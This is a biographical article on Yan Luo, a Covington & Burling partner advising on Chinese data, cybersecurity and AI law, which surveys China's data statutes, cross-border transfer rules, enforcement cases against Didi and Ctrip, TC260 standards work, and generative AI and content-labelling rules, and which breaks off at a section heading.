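# Yan Luo, Covington & Burling partner advising on Chinese data and technology law

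## Education, career and recognition

Yan Luo is a partner at the law firm Covington & Burling who advises companies on Chinese rules about data privacy, cybersecurity and technology. Her clients include multinationals with operations in China and Chinese technology companies that have to comply with European and American law. Covington, an American firm founded in 1919, reports having more than 1,300 lawyers in 13 offices, including Beijing, Shanghai, Brussels and Palo Alto, in T2RL's conference profile *Covington & Burling LLP*. Covington describes its work on its home page as "at the intersection of law and policy", and many of its lawyers work on matters involving government agencies and their requirements. The directory publisher Law.asia lists antitrust, anti-corruption, international trade, corporate work and disputes among the firm's key practice areas.

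Much of the public information about Luo's career comes from Covington, and profiles elsewhere often reprint the firm's text. For example, Stanford Law School's 2024 speaker page, *Yan Luo*, credits its biography to the firm. The main exception is a 2019 news report in Global Data Review, a trade publication on data law.

### The Chinese regulator and the three data laws

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's main regulator for cybersecurity and privacy. It drafts detailed rules under the statutes, reviews certain transfers of data abroad and punishes violations. According to Inside Privacy, Covington's blog on privacy and cybersecurity law, the CAC released guidance on 31 August 2022 on how organisations should apply for the security assessment of data transfers abroad. The rules on that assessment were due to take effect the next day.

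Three statutes form the core of the field. The Cybersecurity Law (CSL) passed on 7 November 2016 and took effect on 1 June 2017. The Data Security Law (DSL), in force since 1 September 2021, covers all kinds of data from a national security standpoint. The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) is China's first comprehensive law on personal data. The legislature adopted it on 20 August 2021 and it took effect on 1 November, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *China's New Comprehensive Data Protection Law* (2021).

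Luo explained in *Go with the flow* (EURObiz, 2017) that no binding law had set general limits on sending data out of China before the CSL. Article 37 of the CSL requires operators of "critical information infrastructure" to store personal information and important data inside the country, and generally to pass a security assessment before sending any of it abroad. The CAC then proposed extending some of these duties to "network operators", a much broader class. A foreign company with a single global customer database now had to work out whether it was a network operator and which of its data counted as important. In *National Cybersecurity Awareness Month Q&A with Yan Luo* (Inside Privacy, October 2017), Luo identified Article 37 as the provision likely to worry multinationals most and advised them to assess their data flows before a regulator asked.

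### Washington and Brussels

Luo came to this field from trade and competition law. Before joining Covington, she spent time in Washington, DC, at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Covington's biography of Luo describes an internship with the FTC's Office of International Affairs, but Clark (2019), in the Global Data Review report *Covington promotes data lawyer in Beijing*, wrote that she had worked at the agency as a consultant. Neither account gives dates. "Internship" is probably the safer word, since the firm's account is more specific and a law firm has little reason to make a partner's past sound more junior than it was.

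She also practised in Brussels, where, according to Covington, she represented major Chinese companies before the European Commission and national authorities in EU member states on trade, competition and public procurement. Covington's biography names neither these clients nor her employer there. In a trade case, for instance, a Chinese manufacturer accused of "dumping", or exporting goods at less than their normal value, has to answer a foreign regulator's questions under unfamiliar rules and may face extra import duties. Luo later worked for Western companies facing much the same problem in China.

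### Education: the 2008 thesis and the 2010 book

Covington mentions no degree for Luo in its biography or its 2019 announcement of new partners. Little can be concluded from this, because the announcement gave the education of 11 of the 14 new partners, all of whom had studied at American law schools, and left it out for the three in London, Dubai and Beijing.

A thesis and a book nevertheless suggest that Luo has a doctorate. In *Exploring the rise of legalization in the World Trade Organization*, a law thesis at Queen Mary, University of London, Luo (2008) argued that world trade rules had become more binding and precise over sixty years, with a larger role for the bodies that interpret and enforce them. Luo used anti-dumping law to trace the uneven effects of this change on the European Union and China. Kluwer Law International published the 248-page book, *Anti-dumping in the WTO, the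 EU and China* (2010), on 3 March 2010, with a subtitle close to the thesis's main title. It includes chapters on the European anti-dumping regime and China's anti-dumping activity at the WTO. According to the publisher's summary, Luo concludes that even after decades of rule-making, national anti-dumping investigations often disappoint people who put their faith in international law, and governments cannot always challenge the results through the WTO's dispute system.

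A library record lists "Luo, Yan, Dr." as the author of *Anti-dumping in the WTO, the EU, and China*. For a presentation of the book, the European Centre for International Political Economy, a Brussels think tank, introduced Dr Yan Luo in its *Antidumping* as a specialist in EU and Chinese trade and competition law at the law firm Hammonds in Brussels. Dr Luo had also practised in Beijing and Washington and advised companies and the Chinese government.

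This is likely the same person as the Covington partner, although ECIPE did not mention Covington and Covington's biography includes neither the thesis nor the book. The name, the three cities and the specialism match. The dates also fit, since the author was in Brussels at about the time the book came out and the Covington lawyer was in Beijing from 2011. Yan Luo is not a rare name, but two lawyers with that name are unlikely to have such similar practices in the same cities. If the match is right, Luo has a doctorate in law.

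### Beijing, from associate to partner

Luo joined Covington's Beijing office as an associate in 2011 and later became of counsel, as Clark reported. Of counsel is a senior post at Covington that lawyers reach by promotion, and Luo held it before becoming a partner. Covington (2016) announced eight promotions to of counsel, effective 1 April 2016, but Luo's was not among them, so she must have been promoted at another time.

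The office suited her background. The legal directory Chambers notes the Covington China trade team's expertise in anti-dumping proceedings, and several of the team's lawyers were formerly trade officials in the United States or China.

Her practice then moved toward data. National Law Review's *Yan Luo*, a profile from her time as of counsel, lists international trade first, followed by cybersecurity and antitrust. By October 2017, Inside Privacy described her only as an adviser on Chinese cybersecurity and data protection rules. It credited her with two years of work on nearly all aspects of the CSL, which means she began around 2015, about a year before the law passed. When she became a partner in 2019, data privacy and cybersecurity came first in the list of her fields and trade came last. *Yan Luo*, a 2024 profile by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), pairs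 privacy and cybersecurity with national security, and Covington's biography now adds geopolitical risk in artificial intelligence and semiconductors.

Covington promoted Luo and 13 other lawyers in eight offices to partner on 1 October 2019. Luo was the only new partner in Beijing and the only one whose practice, as the firm described it, centred on data privacy and cybersecurity. Nine of the 14 were women and six came from ethnically diverse backgrounds, by the firm's count, and its chair, Timothy Hester, presented the promotions as evidence of progress on diversity.

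Covington had a partner for Chinese data law in Beijing two years before the DSL and the PIPL, two of the three main statutes in the field. The third, the CSL, had been in force for a little over two years. This suggests there was already a market for this kind of advice.

Luo told Global Data Review that the promotion was a "privilege". She called the firm's data practice "tech-savvy", said it helped Chinese technology companies to succeed, and praised a network of offices that lets clients reach a lawyer "around the clock". Working with colleagues around the world, she said, had "broadened my horizons". Such remarks are customary on a promotion, but her mention of Chinese technology companies shows that by 2019 she counted their affairs abroad as a central part of the practice, alongside the problems of foreign companies in China.

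Beijing was her only stated base for some years after the promotion. The Privacy + Security Academy listed her there for a conference session in about 2020, as did Privacy Laws & Business in about early 2021 for *China's data privacy law*, its podcast on the draft PIPL. By 2024 she was dividing her time between Beijing and Palo Alto, according to the IAPP. Palo Alto is close to many of the American technology companies that Chinese data rules affect. How she splits her time today is less clear. Covington's site still carried her biography in April 2026, and in July 2026 Inside Privacy still listed her as an author, with a recent post on amendments to the CSL at the top of her page.

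### Recognition

Luo's best-known distinction is a place on Global Data Review's 2018 "40 Under 40" list, the publication's first. Her firm, Covington, announced the award and described the 40 people listed as "the best and the brightest" among data lawyers worldwide. Clark also mentioned the award in Global Data Review a year later. Luo's inclusion suggests that specialist editors saw Chinese data law as part of an international field and her as one of its prominent younger practitioners. She was still of counsel or an associate at the time. Covington attributed her selection to her advice on Chinese and European rules and her part in an expert group on national AI standards.

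Luo is also a Certified Information Privacy Professional for Asia (CIPP/Asia), according to a 2023 version of Stanford Law School's biography *Yan Luo*. The IAPP awards this certificate to people who pass its examination on privacy law in the region, and it is not a licence to practise law. The same biography describes her as an active member of the American Bar Association's antitrust section, which relates to her earlier competition work.

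Covington also says that leading media outlets, including the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times*, frequently quote her. The firm is the only source for the claim about those two newspapers. The 2019 report in Global Data Review quotes her directly, including on her clients' difficulties. Luo told Clark that a major challenge was the "uncertainties created by the extraterritorial effects" of data laws in major jurisdictions. Extraterritorial laws apply to conduct outside the country that made them. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, can bind a Chinese company with no European office if it offers goods or services to people in the EU. Luo also said it was hard to build a compliance programme that could "meet the constantly evolving requirements in all jurisdictions simultaneously", and that local laws typically don't account for the global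 nature of trade in data. China had no comprehensive personal data statute at the time. The PIPL, which came two years later, added to the problem she described because it also has extraterritorial provisions.

The legal directory Chambers ranks both law firms and individual lawyers. It places Covington in Band 2, the second tier, of its worldwide table for data protection and commends the firm's "highly skilled teams" in Britain, China and continental Europe. It names David Fagan, a partner in Washington, as the key contact. Chambers also places Covington in Band 2 for trade law in China, where it singles out Timothy Stratford, the head of the Beijing trade practice. Both rankings are of the firm rather than of Luo, though she may well have contributed to the standing of both teams.

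Chambers' narrower table, *TMT* (2026), ranks 15 international firms for data protection and privacy work in China, but Covington is not one of them. DLA Piper and Morrison Foerster share the top band. Firms compete for such work. Morrison Foerster, for example, advertised a webinar for November 2026, *China's Data, Cyber + Privacy Landscape* (2026), on cross-border transfers, data localisation (the duty to store data inside the country) and "important data", subjects on which Luo also advises. But a firm's absence from a table is weak evidence about the quality of its lawyers, and weaker still about any one of them. Chambers relies heavily on material that firms submit and on interviews with clients they put forward, so a firm may be missing only because it did not seek a place in that category.

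## Advising clients and working on Chinese standards

### Types of client work

The names of Luo's clients are not public, and Covington describes them only by industry and problem. Most of the work Covington describes is for multinationals in cloud computing, consumer brands and financial services that have to follow data rules in China and other large Asian markets. These companies need to know which data they must keep on servers inside the country and which they may send to headquarters. Some face cybersecurity inspections or audits. Others are negotiating a deal and need advice on the data that comes with it. For instance, a foreign buyer of a Chinese retailer acquires a customer database that it might not be allowed to copy to its systems abroad.

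Luo also advises Chinese technology companies on complying with the GDPR and the California Consumer Privacy Act, which gives Californians rights over the data businesses hold about them. When Covington announced her "40 Under 40" award in 2018, it cited her work on GDPR compliance for Chinese clients, data-related transactions for American companies, and China's changing rules for reporting data breaches.

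More recently, Luo has helped technology companies assess how geopolitical shifts could affect their AI and semiconductor businesses. The firm does not say which shifts, but export controls are an obvious candidate because they determine which chips a company may sell to China. Luo's early years in trade law would be useful there.

### Sending data out of China

Cross-border data transfer is the easiest part of the practice for outsiders to follow, because the rules are public and Luo has written about them at nearly every stage. A company makes such a transfer when it sends data out of China or gives someone abroad access to data stored in China.

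Article 38 of the PIPL sets out three routes for sending personal data abroad, as Inside Privacy explained in mid-2022. A company can pass a government security assessment, sign a standard contract with the overseas recipient using the CAC's template, or obtain certification under a government-authorised scheme.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued detailed measures on the security assessment after the law itself, on 7 July 2022. They took effect on 1 September, a schedule that Luo called "very tight". The measures, *数据出境安全评估办法* (2022), require a company to first assess the risks itself, including the volume and sensitivity of the data and the recipient's ability to protect it. The company then applies to the national CAC through the provincial office. The original thresholds were low. A company needed an assessment to send any personal data abroad if it handled the data of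 a million people, or if it had sent out the personal data of 100,000 people or the sensitive personal data of 10,000 since 1 January of the previous year.

Rules on the standard contract followed in February 2023 and took effect on 1 June, with a six-month grace period. Companies also have to file the contract, and Inside Privacy reported that the CAC published its filing guidance only a day before the rules took effect. Luo's post on the contract concluded that all three routes now had implementing rules and that enforcement had become more likely.

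Seven months later the CAC proposed to relax the system. The final version, the Provisions on Promoting and Standardizing Cross-Border Data Flows, took effect on 22 March 2024. Three days later Luo and Dan (2024), in *China Eases Restrictions on Cross-Border Data Flows*, told companies that many of them might no longer need any of the three routes. The Provisions exempt several kinds of transfer:

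- data that an individual's contract makes it necessary to send, as with a hotel booking, a cross-border purchase or a visa application
- employees' data needed for managing staff across borders, under lawful workplace rules or a collective agreement
- data needed in an emergency to protect someone's life, health or property
- foreign data that a company processes in China and sends out again without adding any Chinese personal or important data
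- data from trade, transport, academic cooperation, manufacturing or marketing that contains no personal or important data

Free trade zones can exempt more transfers. A zone may draw up a "negative list" of data that still needs one of the routes, and companies in the zone can send any other data abroad without one.

The Provisions also settled when companies must seek an assessment for "important data", the legal category for data that could harm national security or the public interest if leaked. Luo and Dan explained that a company need not do so unless a regulator has told it that its data is important or has announced this publicly.

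For transfers outside the exemptions, the route depends mainly on how many people's data a company has sent abroad since 1 January of the current year.

| Data sent abroad since 1 January | Route |
|---|---|
| Ordinary personal data of fewer than 100,000 people, and no sensitive data | None needed |
| Ordinary personal data of 100,000 to just under 1 million people, or sensitive data of fewer than 10,000 | Standard contract or certification |
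| Ordinary personal data of 1 million people or more, or sensitive data of 10,000 or more | Security assessment |
| Important data, or personal data sent by an operator of critical information infrastructure | Security assessment, whatever the number |

A hypothetical clothing retailer sends its Chinese customers' names, email addresses and purchase histories to its head office in Europe for marketing. None of the data is sensitive or important, no exemption applies, and the retailer does not operate critical infrastructure. In one year it sends the data of 400,000 customers. Under Article 8 of *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (translated by Hao, 2024), it has to sign a standard contract with the head office or obtain certification. The next year it sends the data of 1.2 million customers, which is over the Article 7 threshold of one million, so it needs a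 security assessment. The assessment has to come before the transfer, so a retailer that expects to pass one million in the autumn should apply well before then.

Luo and Dan pointed out that exempt transfers do not count towards the thresholds. Suppose that 900,000 of the 1.2 million customers had ordered goods from a warehouse abroad, and the retailer sent their data out only to deliver the orders. The contract exemption would cover those transfers, leaving 300,000 people, and the retailer could use a standard contract after all. The threshold is lower for sensitive data. If the retailer had added the bank details of 10,000 customers in the first year, it would have needed a security assessment even though its total was only 400,000. Under the 2022 rules, 400,000 customers would have required an assessment even without the bank details.

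A company that qualifies for an exemption still has other duties under the PIPL. It must tell people about the transfer, obtain their separate consent where the law requires it, and assess the effect on their privacy. Once it handles the data of a million people, including those whose data stays in China, it must also report its data protection officer's details to the CAC through an online system that opened in July 2025.

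Certification was the last route to receive its own full measures. The CAC and the State Administration for Market Regulation issued them in October 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Data Privacy and Cybersecurity 2025 Year in Review* (2026). The measures did not change the thresholds. *China issues Measures for the Certification of the Cross-Border Transfer*, by the law firm CMS, explains that certification covers the same middle range as the standard contract and is closed to operators of critical information infrastructure. It was therefore open to the retailer with 400,000 customers but not to the one with 1.2 million.

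### Enforcement: Didi and Ctrip

Luo wrote as a commentator about the field's best-known enforcement case, which concerns Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company. On 2 July 2021, just after Didi's initial public offering, the CAC's Cybersecurity Review Office announced a review of the company. DigiChina's *CAC Announces ‘Cybersecurity Review’ of Ride-Hailing Giant Didi, Just After Its IPO* (2021) translates the notice. On 4 July the CAC separately ordered app stores to remove Didi's app for illegally collecting and using personal information. On 5 July the office opened reviews of three more apps, from two other companies. None of the four apps could register new users during the reviews.

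Cybersecurity review was an unusual choice of procedure, because regulators had designed it to check whether equipment and services bought by operators of critical information infrastructure put national security at risk. In Inside Privacy's *China Initiates Cybersecurity Review of Didi Chuxing*, Luo suggested that the office might now be looking at "national data security risks" more broadly. She cited commentators in *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, who worried that a company listing in the United States might have to disclose important data to American regulators. She also noted that the DSL, which was about to take effect, provided for security reviews of data activities in general, so more such cases were possible. She wrote that it was unclear whether the order to remove the app was related to the review.

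On 21 July 2022, more than a year after the review began, the CAC fined Didi RMB 8.026 billion (about $1.2 billion) and its chief executive and president RMB 1 million each. Luo and her colleague Nicholas Shepherd observed in *China Imposes $1.2 Billion Fine for Data Violations* that the public notice gave little detail. Most of what they could report came from a CAC spokesperson, who counted 16 violations. These included illegally collecting passengers' screenshots, clipboard contents, lists of installed apps and facial recognition data, and failing to explain accurately why Didi processed 19 types of personal information. Luo and Shepherd dated the start of the violations to May 2015, whereas Simmons & Simmons' *China fines Didi USD 1.18 billion for data violations* gives June. Both dates are earlier than any of the three data laws, but the CAC treated the conduct as continuing, so each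 law applied from the day it came into force.

The fined company, Didi Global, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands. According to Reed Smith (2022), the CAC held Didi Global responsible because it controlled the group's data processing in China, and so confirmed that Chinese data law can reach companies abroad. The fine was an example of the cross-border uncertainty Luo had described to Clark in 2019, here affecting the foreign parent of a Chinese business.

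The violations the CAC described in Didi's case concerned the collection and use of data, not the export routes. The largest fine under the transfer rules is much smaller. In July 2026 the CAC's Shanghai office disclosed that it had fined Ctrip's Shanghai branch RMB 10 million, about $1.4 million, for exporting personal data without meeting the security assessment requirements. Ctrip is the mainland Chinese business of Trip.com Group, a travel company based in Singapore.

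The regulator gave few details, so companies have to guess exactly what Ctrip did wrong. China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026) presumes that Ctrip skipped the assessment, filed it badly, or used a standard contract or certification when it had too many customers for either. It also infers that some of the exported data went beyond what bookings required, since flight and hotel reservations fall under the contract exemption. Both inferences are reasonable, but the regulator confirmed neither. The size of the fine does show that the regulator treated the conduct as serious, because the PIPL caps fines at RMB 1 million in ordinary cases. Serious cases allow up to RMB 50 million, or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover, so Ctrip's fine was well below the maximum.

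Luo expected in 2023 that enforcement would come after the rules, and it has, but how far it has intensified is disputable. China Briefing took the Ctrip fine as a sign of growing pressure. Three months earlier, when the CAC and two ministries announced a national campaign against unlawful handling of personal data, China Briefing's *China 2026 Personal Information Protection Enforcement* (2026) had argued that the campaign was a normal stage in applying the PIPL and not a sudden escalation. A single fine can't settle which reading is right, but the practical advice for foreign companies is much the same either way, because the campaign covers them too, including those whose apps rely on other companies' software to collect data.

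### TC260 and the AI standards group

Chinese statutes leave many technical details to standards, and Luo has helped write some of these and has advised companies on them. TC260, the main committee for cybersecurity and data standards, had published more than 400 national standards by April 2026 and had over 80 in development, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026). SESEC is a project, part-funded by the European Commission, that follows Chinese standards for European industry.

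In 2023 Stanford Law School reported that Luo chaired Covington's membership in two TC260 working groups. The wording suggests that she led the firm's participation, not the groups. The same biography described her as an expert in China's standard-setting group for "Artificial Intelligence and Ethics". This may be the expert group that Covington mentioned in 2018, which advised the Chinese government on its draft national AI standards. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) describes work on risk management and trustworthiness by SC42, China's national subcommittee for AI standards. It is unclear from Luo's biographies whether her group belonged to SC42.

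Luo appears to have held these roles in 2023 but may since have given them up. Stanford's 2024 biography leaves them out, but it is a short extract from the firm's text and omits other things too. Their absence from Covington's current, much fuller profile is stronger evidence that she no longer holds them. The firm rewrote that profile to include her newer geopolitical work, and would have had good reason to keep a current seat on a Chinese standards body.

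Anyone from a government department to a private citizen can propose a mandatory national standard. If the Standardization Administration of China approves the proposal, the responsible department usually assigns the project to a technical committee such as TC260. The committee gathers experts to write a draft, invites public comments and holds a technical review, with a vote if the reviewers can't agree. After publication, the department re-examines the standard at least every five years. Kamensky (2020) describes these steps in *Standards Setting in China*, a report for the US-China Business Council, and explains that normally only national standards may be mandatory. Many others are formally voluntary.

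In practice the regulator often starts the process. In November 2025 the CAC published draft rules for security labels on internet-connected products, beginning with home cameras. In March 2026 TC260's secretariat issued a draft guide to testing the cameras, and a few weeks later one of the working groups discussed turning the guide into a national standard with three levels of security. The CAC has also proposed a mandatory standard for AI agents, with the state-owned operator China Mobile leading the drafting. Some participants object that the technology is immature and that the draft does not clearly define an agent.

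Foreign companies had little part in this work before 2016. That January, TC260 grew to 81 members, mostly Chinese officials and domestic technology companies, as The Paypers' *China takes new move in drafting cybersecurity rules* reported. The same year, it let Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and IBM help draft rules instead of only observing, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in CircleID's *China Taking Steps to Show it is Responsive to Foreign Concerns* (2016). Covington is an American firm, so it is unlikely to have become a full member before 2016.

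Membership does not guarantee influence. Kamensky interviewed more than 30 people from member companies, standards bodies and think tanks, and found that access had improved but the government kept tight control of the agenda. Early drafting was often open only to invited experts. Two of TC260's working groups admitted no foreign companies. No written policy excluded them, but their applications went unanswered. Companies could not find out whether anyone had considered their comments. Two thirds of the council's members felt they were not treated the same as Chinese companies. They had most influence when a proposal helped the government meet one of its stated goals.

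Those findings date from early 2020, and access has probably widened since. TC260's new working group on AI security has 89 members, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens. SESEC sees this as a sign of growing international engagement. But a membership list shows only who may attend, and most of the obstacles Kamensky described arose after a company had been admitted, or in meetings held elsewhere.

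Luo's dual role benefits her clients, because a lawyer who attends drafting meetings learns early what regulators want and which points remain open. For example, one proposal before TC260's data security group in 2026 would require AI services to let users opt out, within four clicks, of having their data used for training. A company that hears of this at the proposal stage has time to redesign its product or object. The dual role could also create a conflict of interest, since a lawyer might press for wording that suits a client. Standards committees everywhere run this risk because they draw their experts from the industries they regulate. In TC260's case, the government's control over the agenda limits what any one member could gain.

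Companies without a seat can still comment on published drafts. In September 2026 USITO, a trade association for American technology companies in China, was collecting its members' views on a TC260 guide to developing AI agents securely. Changing a standard is harder once a draft exists, but companies told Kamensky that comments can still lead to changes if a large part of the industry objects.

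## Published analyses and co-authors

### Outlets and bylines

Luo publishes mostly on Inside Privacy, where she has posted since at least 2018. Her posts cover the data laws and transfer rules, as well as encryption, children's data, banking data and the personal information that Chinese authorities collected during the coronavirus outbreak. She writes for companies and often publishes quickly. Her post with two colleagues on China's final rules for generative AI came out the day after the regulator issued them.

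Luo has also appeared at least four times on the Inside Privacy Audiocast, the blog's podcast. The host, Dan Cooper, spoke with Luo and Zhijing Yu about China's general approach to data protection in episode 9 and the PIPL in episode 16. He and Luo discussed the draft DSL in episode 14 and the draft standard contract for data transfers in episode 19.

Outside the firm, the IAPP's Privacy Advisor has published her articles on the PIPL, Chinese enforcement agencies, data localisation and the draft standard contract. DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, published a short comment by Luo and a colleague in 2023. The text is often much the same as in the firm's own publications. The Privacy Advisor article comparing the PIPL with the GDPR is nearly identical to the Inside Privacy version, and the DigiChina comment reuses sentences from a blog post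 of the same month.

Inside Privacy's current pages are not a reliable record of everyone who wrote a post. An April 2023 post about generative AI now lists only Luo and Nicholas Shepherd, but a copy on the news site PYMNTS credits Luo, Xuezi Dan, Vicky Liu and Shepherd. The comparison of the PIPL and the GDPR now lists only Luo, but a blogger called Dissent (2021) credited it to Luo and Yu when it was new. The blog probably removes the names of authors who leave the firm. Three of the AI posts described below, from early 2022, August 2023 and March 2025, now list only Luo and may also have had other authors.

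Her regular co-authors have mostly been junior colleagues in her practice. The IAPP describes Dan as an associate in Beijing who works on data transfers, localisation and cybersecurity compliance. It lists Liu as a legal consultant in the same office with a law degree from Emory University, and credits Liu on the Privacy Advisor version of the PIPL article. Yu has since moved to the law firm Cooley in Singapore, where the IAPP lists him as an associate. Shepherd is an associate in Washington who advises on the GDPR and previously worked in Europe for seven years, which is useful background for posts that compare Chinese and European rules.

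### A typical post: the PIPL and the GDPR

In most posts, Luo and her co-authors report what a regulator or the legislature has issued, point out changes from the draft, explain who must comply and by when, and note what remains unclear. *Analyzing China's PIPL and How It Compares to the EU's GDPR*, which Luo and Yu published on Inside Privacy in August 2021, does all of this at some length. The PIPL had been adopted days earlier and would take effect in ten weeks. Companies that had already built GDPR compliance programmes needed to know how much of that work they could reuse.

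Companies could reuse a good deal. Luo and Yu found that the two laws define personal information similarly and set similarly strict conditions for consent, which people must give freely and can withdraw. Both laws also apply to companies abroad, including those that only analyse the behaviour of people inside the territory, and require these companies to have a local representative.

The main difference is that the GDPR lets a company use data without consent for its "legitimate interests", unless the individual's rights outweigh them, while the PIPL has no such ground. A European retailer that screens orders for fraud, for example, can often rely on legitimate interests at home. In China it would have to get customers' consent or fit the screening under another ground, such as necessity for a contract or a legal duty. The PIPL does have an express ground for managing staff.

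The PIPL also requires separate consent for some activities, including handling sensitive data, publishing personal data, sharing it with another company that will decide how to use it, and sending it abroad. A single "I agree" box at registration would not cover these. The PIPL requires only a "timely" answer when individuals make requests, such as for a copy of their data, whereas the GDPR normally allows one month.

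Luo and Yu highlighted that the final law, unlike the draft, lets individuals sue a company that refuses such a request. They expected this change to encourage litigation.

They also noted that the PIPL does not specify whether its cap on fines is 5 percent of worldwide turnover or only of turnover in China. For a company that earns RMB 100 billion worldwide and RMB 4 billion in China, the cap could be RMB 5 billion or RMB 200 million.

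The PIPL required companies handling more than "a certain volume" of personal data to appoint a data protection officer and report the officer's details to the CAC, but the volume was undefined for years. Luo's July 2025 post on Inside Privacy, *China's DPO Reporting Requirement Now in Effect*, explains that the threshold of one million people was set only in February 2025, in rules on compliance audits. According to DLA Piper's *China DPOs must be registered before 29 August 2025* (2025), companies already over the threshold when the CAC's reporting system opened on 18 July had until 29 August to register, and companies that reach it later have 30 working days. The duty extends to foreign companies that the PIPL covers. DLA Piper found it unclear whether related companies had to combine their numbers.

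### Recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis

Luo was writing about Chinese AI standards by about 2018, but her main series on AI rules begins in early 2022 with Inside Privacy's *China Takes the Lead on Regulating Novel Technologies*. It covers two sets of rules. The first, which four agencies issued on 4 January 2022, governs algorithms that recommend, rank or filter content or assign work to people. The second, then a draft, governs deepfakes and other "deep synthesis", the use of algorithms to generate or alter text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes.

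Under the recommendation rules, a service must let users turn off recommendations based on their personal profile and delete the labels attached to them. It must also block illegal content and promote content in line with "mainstream" values, and it may not fake likes or manipulate search rankings. The deep synthesis draft required providers to label synthetic content, check users' real identities and get separate consent before altering someone's face or voice. App stores would have to remove apps that broke the rules.

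Luo considered China one of the first countries to regulate these technologies directly. The European Union had no comprehensive rules on recommendation algorithms, although it already required online platforms to explain to business users how they ranked products. Luo left open whether the Chinese rules covered a company that only sells an algorithm for others to use.

The recommendation rules took effect in March 2022 and the deep synthesis rules in January 2023. Zhichao Duan, a partner at the Chinese law firm Han Kun, listed both as in force in February 2026. Companies still have to file their algorithms with the CAC. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that a generative AI product needs a second filing, with the CAC's provincial office.

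### The Generative AI Measures

The second filing comes from the Generative AI Measures, which the CAC published in draft on 11 April 2023. In Inside Privacy's *China Proposes Draft Measures to Regulate Generative AI*, Luo, Dan, Liu and Shepherd explained that providers would be responsible for what their systems produced, would need a security assessment before launch, and could not use training data that infringed intellectual property. The four lawyers found it unclear whether "the public" included business customers and whether the rules reached foreign providers that did not target China. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* also found "the public" ambiguous.

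The final version, which the CAC and six other agencies issued on 13 July 2023, was milder. *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (Luo, Dan and Ponder, 2023) lists three requirements that the agencies dropped: the ban on user profiling, real-name verification, and the three-month deadline for retraining a model to prevent it from producing the same illegal content again.

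| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| User profiling | Banned | No ban |
| Users' real identity | Provider must ask for it | No such duty |
| Illegal output | Filter it and retrain the model within three months | Stop it, correct the problem and report it, with no three-month deadline |
| Security assessment | Before any launch to the public | Only for services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
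| Training data | Must be accurate, objective and diverse | Provider must work to improve these qualities |
| Research and in-house use | Unclear | Outside the Measures if the public has no access |

Dropping the identity check may have made little difference, because the deep synthesis rules cover nearly the same services and their draft included its own identity check.

Luo and colleagues pointed out that the Measures define "provider" so broadly that the term could cover both the developer of a model and a company that builds a product on it. Providers must label their output, handle complaints and avoid collecting unnecessary personal data. They must also explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request. Chinese users may use foreign services, but regulators can have a service blocked if it breaks Chinese rules. The three lawyers thought this could pressure foreign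 companies to comply even though the CAC cannot inspect them directly. The Measures took effect on 15 August 2023 and remain in force, still titled "interim".

Luo, Dan and Jayne Ponder also said that several provisions "remain vague (potentially by design)" and leave room for later guidance. Other specialists had already described such vagueness as a habit of Chinese regulators. In The China Project's podcast *China's draft regulations on generative AI, with Kendra Schaefer and Jeremy Daum* (2023), recorded in April, the consultant Kendra Schaefer said that a one-party government can issue a broad or unfinished rule and revise it later without a long political fight. Jeremy Daum, a legal scholar at Yale, added that rules for a new industry often begin as general principles to give it room to grow, but he made an exception for speech, where the state has long imposed real penalties. *A Quick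 Glance at China's First Regulatory Endeavour on Generative AI*, a legal commentary in the directory Chambers, similarly called the Measures "purposefully reactive, transitional and structural".

Matt Sheehan's 2023 research for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, suggests another motive. He found that controlling information was a central goal of all three sets of rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI. A regulator with that goal has reason to keep a term such as "illegal content" open-ended, so that it can apply the term to new kinds of content.

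Haste could also explain the vague terms. Sheehan also wrote that the CAC "rushed out" the April draft after ChatGPT's success. But haste explains the draft better than the final text, because the agencies then had three months to revise it and removed whole requirements while leaving key terms undefined. The remark plausibly describes how the CAC works, but it is harder to know whether the drafters left any particular term vague on purpose.

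### Labels for AI-generated content

Later guidance filled such a gap in the duty to label AI content. On 25 August 2023, ten days after the Measures took effect, TC260 published technical guidelines on labelling, which Luo explained in Inside Privacy's *Labeling of AI-Generated Content*. A visible notice such as "Generated by AI" had to fill at least 0.3 percent of an image or video, or be at least 20 pixels tall. Images, video and audio also needed a hidden watermark that software could detect. The whole watermark had to be present in any piece of an image that covered more than half of it and measured at least 384 by 384 pixels, and in any five seconds of video or ten seconds of audio, so that cropping a picture or cutting a clip would not easily remove it.

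Luo thought it was unclear how regulators would enforce labelling against the different companies involved in a single service. She advised those interested in the Chinese market to consider the requirements while still developing their products.

China issued binding rules on labeling AI-generated content on 14 March 2025, together with a mandatory national standard. The rules took effect on 1 September. In *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content*, published on Inside Privacy, Luo distinguished explicit labels, which people can see or hear, from implicit labels, which are data inside the file that identify the provider and the content.

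The 2025 rules also apply to platforms that distribute content, such as social networks. If an uploaded file still contains its implicit label, the platform must mark it as AI-generated. If the label is missing but the user reports that AI made the content, the platform marks it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a report, but the platform finds a visible notice or other evidence of AI, it marks the content as suspected AI content. In each case the platform adds its own data to the file. AI-generated content can still go unmarked if the user removes every label and doesn't report it, and the platform finds no other evidence.

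These rules have largely taken over the role of the 2023 guidelines. In Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, an official describes the labelling system as a foundation for governing AI at every stage. Regulators have since proposed to extend labelling in a 2026 draft on digital avatars, which would require a clear label wherever an avatar appears on screen, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*.

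### AI in the Cybersecurity Law

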